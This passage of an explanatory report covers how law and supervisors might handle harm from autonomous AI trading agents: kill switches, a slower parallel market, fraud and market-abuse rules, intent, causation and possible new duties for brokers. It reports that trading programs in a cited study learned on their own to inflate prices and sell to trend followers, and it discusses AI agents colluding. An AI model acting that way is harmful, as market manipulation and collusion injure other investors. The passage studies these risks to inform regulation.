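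In June Breeden (2026), the deputy governor for financial stability, explained in *Agents of change* what supervisors hope to learn from these simulations. Agents that respond alike to the same trigger could amplify volatility in a crisis, so supervisors need to ask whether the financial system can observe and contain what agents do together. They can use the simulations to explore whether agents' goals could include public policy objectives, and whether markets need circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Breeden presented these as possibilities, and added that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research.

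The same speech questioned whether current rules are enough, since "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, called this a potential shift, as the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient. Popowicz (2026) reported that by the end of September the governor, Andrew Bailey, was calling for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation.

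Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, returned to the subject in a speech on 11 November, *Principals and Agents*. He warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee's November assessment examined what happens when many agents respond to similar information.

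Brunnermeier doubts that a kill switch would work in a market that depends on AI. Automated traders supply most of the standing offers to buy and sell, so turning them off would remove the buyers that a falling market needs. It would also leave some funds with an unfinished hedge, because they would have bought one asset but not yet sold another to offset the risk.

The paper's main proposal is to keep a separate, slower market for simple orders, where people can keep trading if the fast, AI-dominated market fails. A regulator could then switch off the fast market and let essential trades move to the slow one. Brunnermeier accepts that this would make markets less liquid in normal times, but argues that it would also preserve human trading skills.

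A separate market would protect people from a breakdown in AI trading better than from a false report, because human traders can read the same report. If both markets list the same shares, a price fall in one will also spread to the other, as anyone allowed to trade in both buys where the shares are cheaper and sells where they are more expensive. The regulator would have to stop trading between the markets quickly, when it might not know which price was right.

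Requiring a person to approve large trades has a similar weakness. Breeden thinks it unrealistic for a person to approve every action, and Brunnermeier warns that people who must approve too often will stop reading what they approve. But if only trades above $100,000 needed approval, none of the 10,000 orders of $16,000 would need it, though they total $160 million.

### When publishing a false report is illegal

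An outsider who plants a false report often breaks existing law, whether people or programs act on it. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5 bans false statements of important facts in connection with buying or selling securities. Courts have held that a public statement can meet the "in connection with" requirement if investors would reasonably rely on it, even if its author never trades. The authorities must prove that the author meant to deceive or, in most appeals courts, was extremely reckless.

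Mark Jakob, who wrote the fake Emulex press release in 2000, was an easy case. He had bet on a fall in the shares, made about $241,000 and was sentenced to 44 months in prison. American authorities also brought fraud charges against James Craig, a trader in Scotland, even though he made only $97 from two hoaxes in 2013. Craig impersonated two research firms on Twitter, and one of the hoaxes sent shares in Audience, an audio technology company, down 28% before the exchange halted trading.

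The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation is broader, banning the spread of information that gives false or misleading signals about a financial instrument if the person knew, or ought to have known, that the information was false. A regulator can therefore fine someone for carelessness. EU law requires member states to make spreading false information a crime only in serious, intentional cases where somebody gains from it. A saboteur who only wants to cause damage could therefore fall outside the criminal offence but still be fined by a regulator.

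The "ought to have known" test also applies to people who pass on a hoax. In November 2016 Bloomberg published headlines from a fake press release about accounting errors at Vinci, a French construction group, and Vinci's shares fell about 18% within minutes. The French regulator's enforcement committee fined Bloomberg €5 million in 2019, and a court later cut the fine to €3 million. The law gives journalists some protection, but the committee found that Bloomberg hadn't checked the release properly. A company that supplies news to thousands of agents could face a similar claim, and it can check each report once on behalf of all of them.

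These laws cover financial markets. A doctored valve rating falls under other rules, such as the American Lanham Act, which lets competitors sue over false advertising. The rival suppliers would probably have a stronger case than any single buyer, because each buyer's 100 valves work well.

An outsider who says nothing false is much harder to hold liable. A comparison site that publishes its biased rule for recommending suppliers, or a platform that makes a genuine promise to pay, hasn't deceived anyone. It is disputed whether real purchases that move a price count as deception, and the Mango Markets ruling left that question open.

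### When nobody intended the harm

Intent is harder to prove when the manipulator is an AI agent. American law bans trades that raise or lower a share's price for the purpose of getting others to buy or sell. The planning programs studied by Dou, Goldstein and Ji learned to inflate a price and sell to trend followers, but their owners had told them only to make money. A prosecutor would need to find a person who intended this, or who saw it happening and let the program continue.

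The EU test for manipulation by trading is first whether an order or trade is likely to give a misleading signal or hold a price at an artificial level, so a regulator can act without proving intent. A trader can defend itself by showing legitimate reasons and an accepted market practice, but showing only that its program chose the trade because it was profitable would be a weak defence.

Brunnermeier suggests going further where AI traders collude in ways nobody can explain. The law could make owners liable for the outcome and require them to prove that they didn't collude, so nobody would have to find intent in a neural network. This rule would be much harder to justify against owners whose agents merely sold in response to the same false report, because their trades can look coordinated too and an honest owner might have no way to prove that its agent had decided alone.

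Changing how markets run would avoid some of these disputes. Brunnermeier proposes that exchanges collect orders and execute them together at random moments, or publish less detailed price data, so that colluding programs couldn't easily tell which of them had stopped colluding. Brunnermeier also proposes requiring a variety of trading designs. Less detailed data would also hide useful information from honest traders.

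### Who was in a position to prevent it

Lawyers usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. If 10,000 agents each sell $16,000 of shares on a false report, removing any one agent cuts total sales by 0.01%. The price would still have fallen about as far, so by this test no single owner caused the crash, even though their agents together did.

Courts have sometimes divided responsibility among companies when they couldn't tell which one had caused a particular injury. In 1980 California's supreme court let women harmed by the drug DES seek damages from its manufacturers in proportion to their market shares, because the women couldn't show whose pills their mothers had taken. But each manufacturer had allegedly sold a defective drug. An owner has done nothing comparable if their agent reasonably decided to sell after reading a report the agent couldn't check,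 and charging the owner for 0.01% of the damage wouldn't help them prevent the next crash.

It is more useful to ask who could have acted. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, does this by sorting systems by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may govern every agent, several may join a shared environment under agreed rules, or agents may meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. As shared governance weakens, the organisation that deployed an agent is less able to apply the available controls itself.

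Agents that trade on public news belong partly to the second group and partly to the third. The exchange has rules that every broker accepts, but nobody governs all the websites that the agents read. An agent's owner can choose careful sources and limit trades based on unconfirmed news. The broker can stagger orders and vary risk thresholds across thousands of accounts, which no single customer can do.

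The provider of a popular model can give the same false report to many copies of it, under different owners' instructions, and measure how often they act alike. Owners and brokers can't easily do this. The provider can't see every agent's final order, so this test would complement the market total rather than replace it. The EU's AI Act already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it doesn't mention synchronised trading. Its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but not trading.

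### Whether the law needs new duties

Those who think existing law suffices have a reasonable case. Fraud law already covers the false report, and financial rules already cover much of the response. American brokers must check orders before they reach an exchange. In 2013 the SEC fined Knight Capital $12 million under that rule, after faulty software cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. EU firms that trade by algorithm must test their systems, avoid contributing to a disorderly market and be able to cancel all their unfilled orders at once. Supervisors can also hold managers to account for programs they don't fully understand. Hall warned in 2024 that heads of trading would be responsible if AI agents went wrong, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*

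The evidence of market-wide harm from language-model agents also comes from simulations, so detailed rules written now could fix the wrong problem. Before Kohli's tests, a regulator might well have required brokers to use several model providers, which would have cost money without affecting market-wide selling.

But most of these rules apply to one firm at a time. Knight's orders were visibly abnormal for Knight, whereas a $16,000 sale is normal for a customer with a $20,000 limit. Customers who connect their own agents aren't trading firms, and Robinhood says it doesn't supervise those agents. It may also be impossible to punish an outsider who is anonymous or abroad. The charges over the White House tweet came three years later, for hacking and a terrorism hoax, against two men believed to be in Syria.

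The evidence supports a few narrow duties better than a new offence of taking part in a combined harm. Brokers with many agent accounts could report their combined trades daily, in the form Kohli describes, and could avoid giving every account the same risk threshold. Neither duty requires anyone to prove intent or decide which of 10,000 sales caused a crash. A participation limit is harder to justify before supervisors have seen real totals, because it would sometimes stop people from selling on true news.
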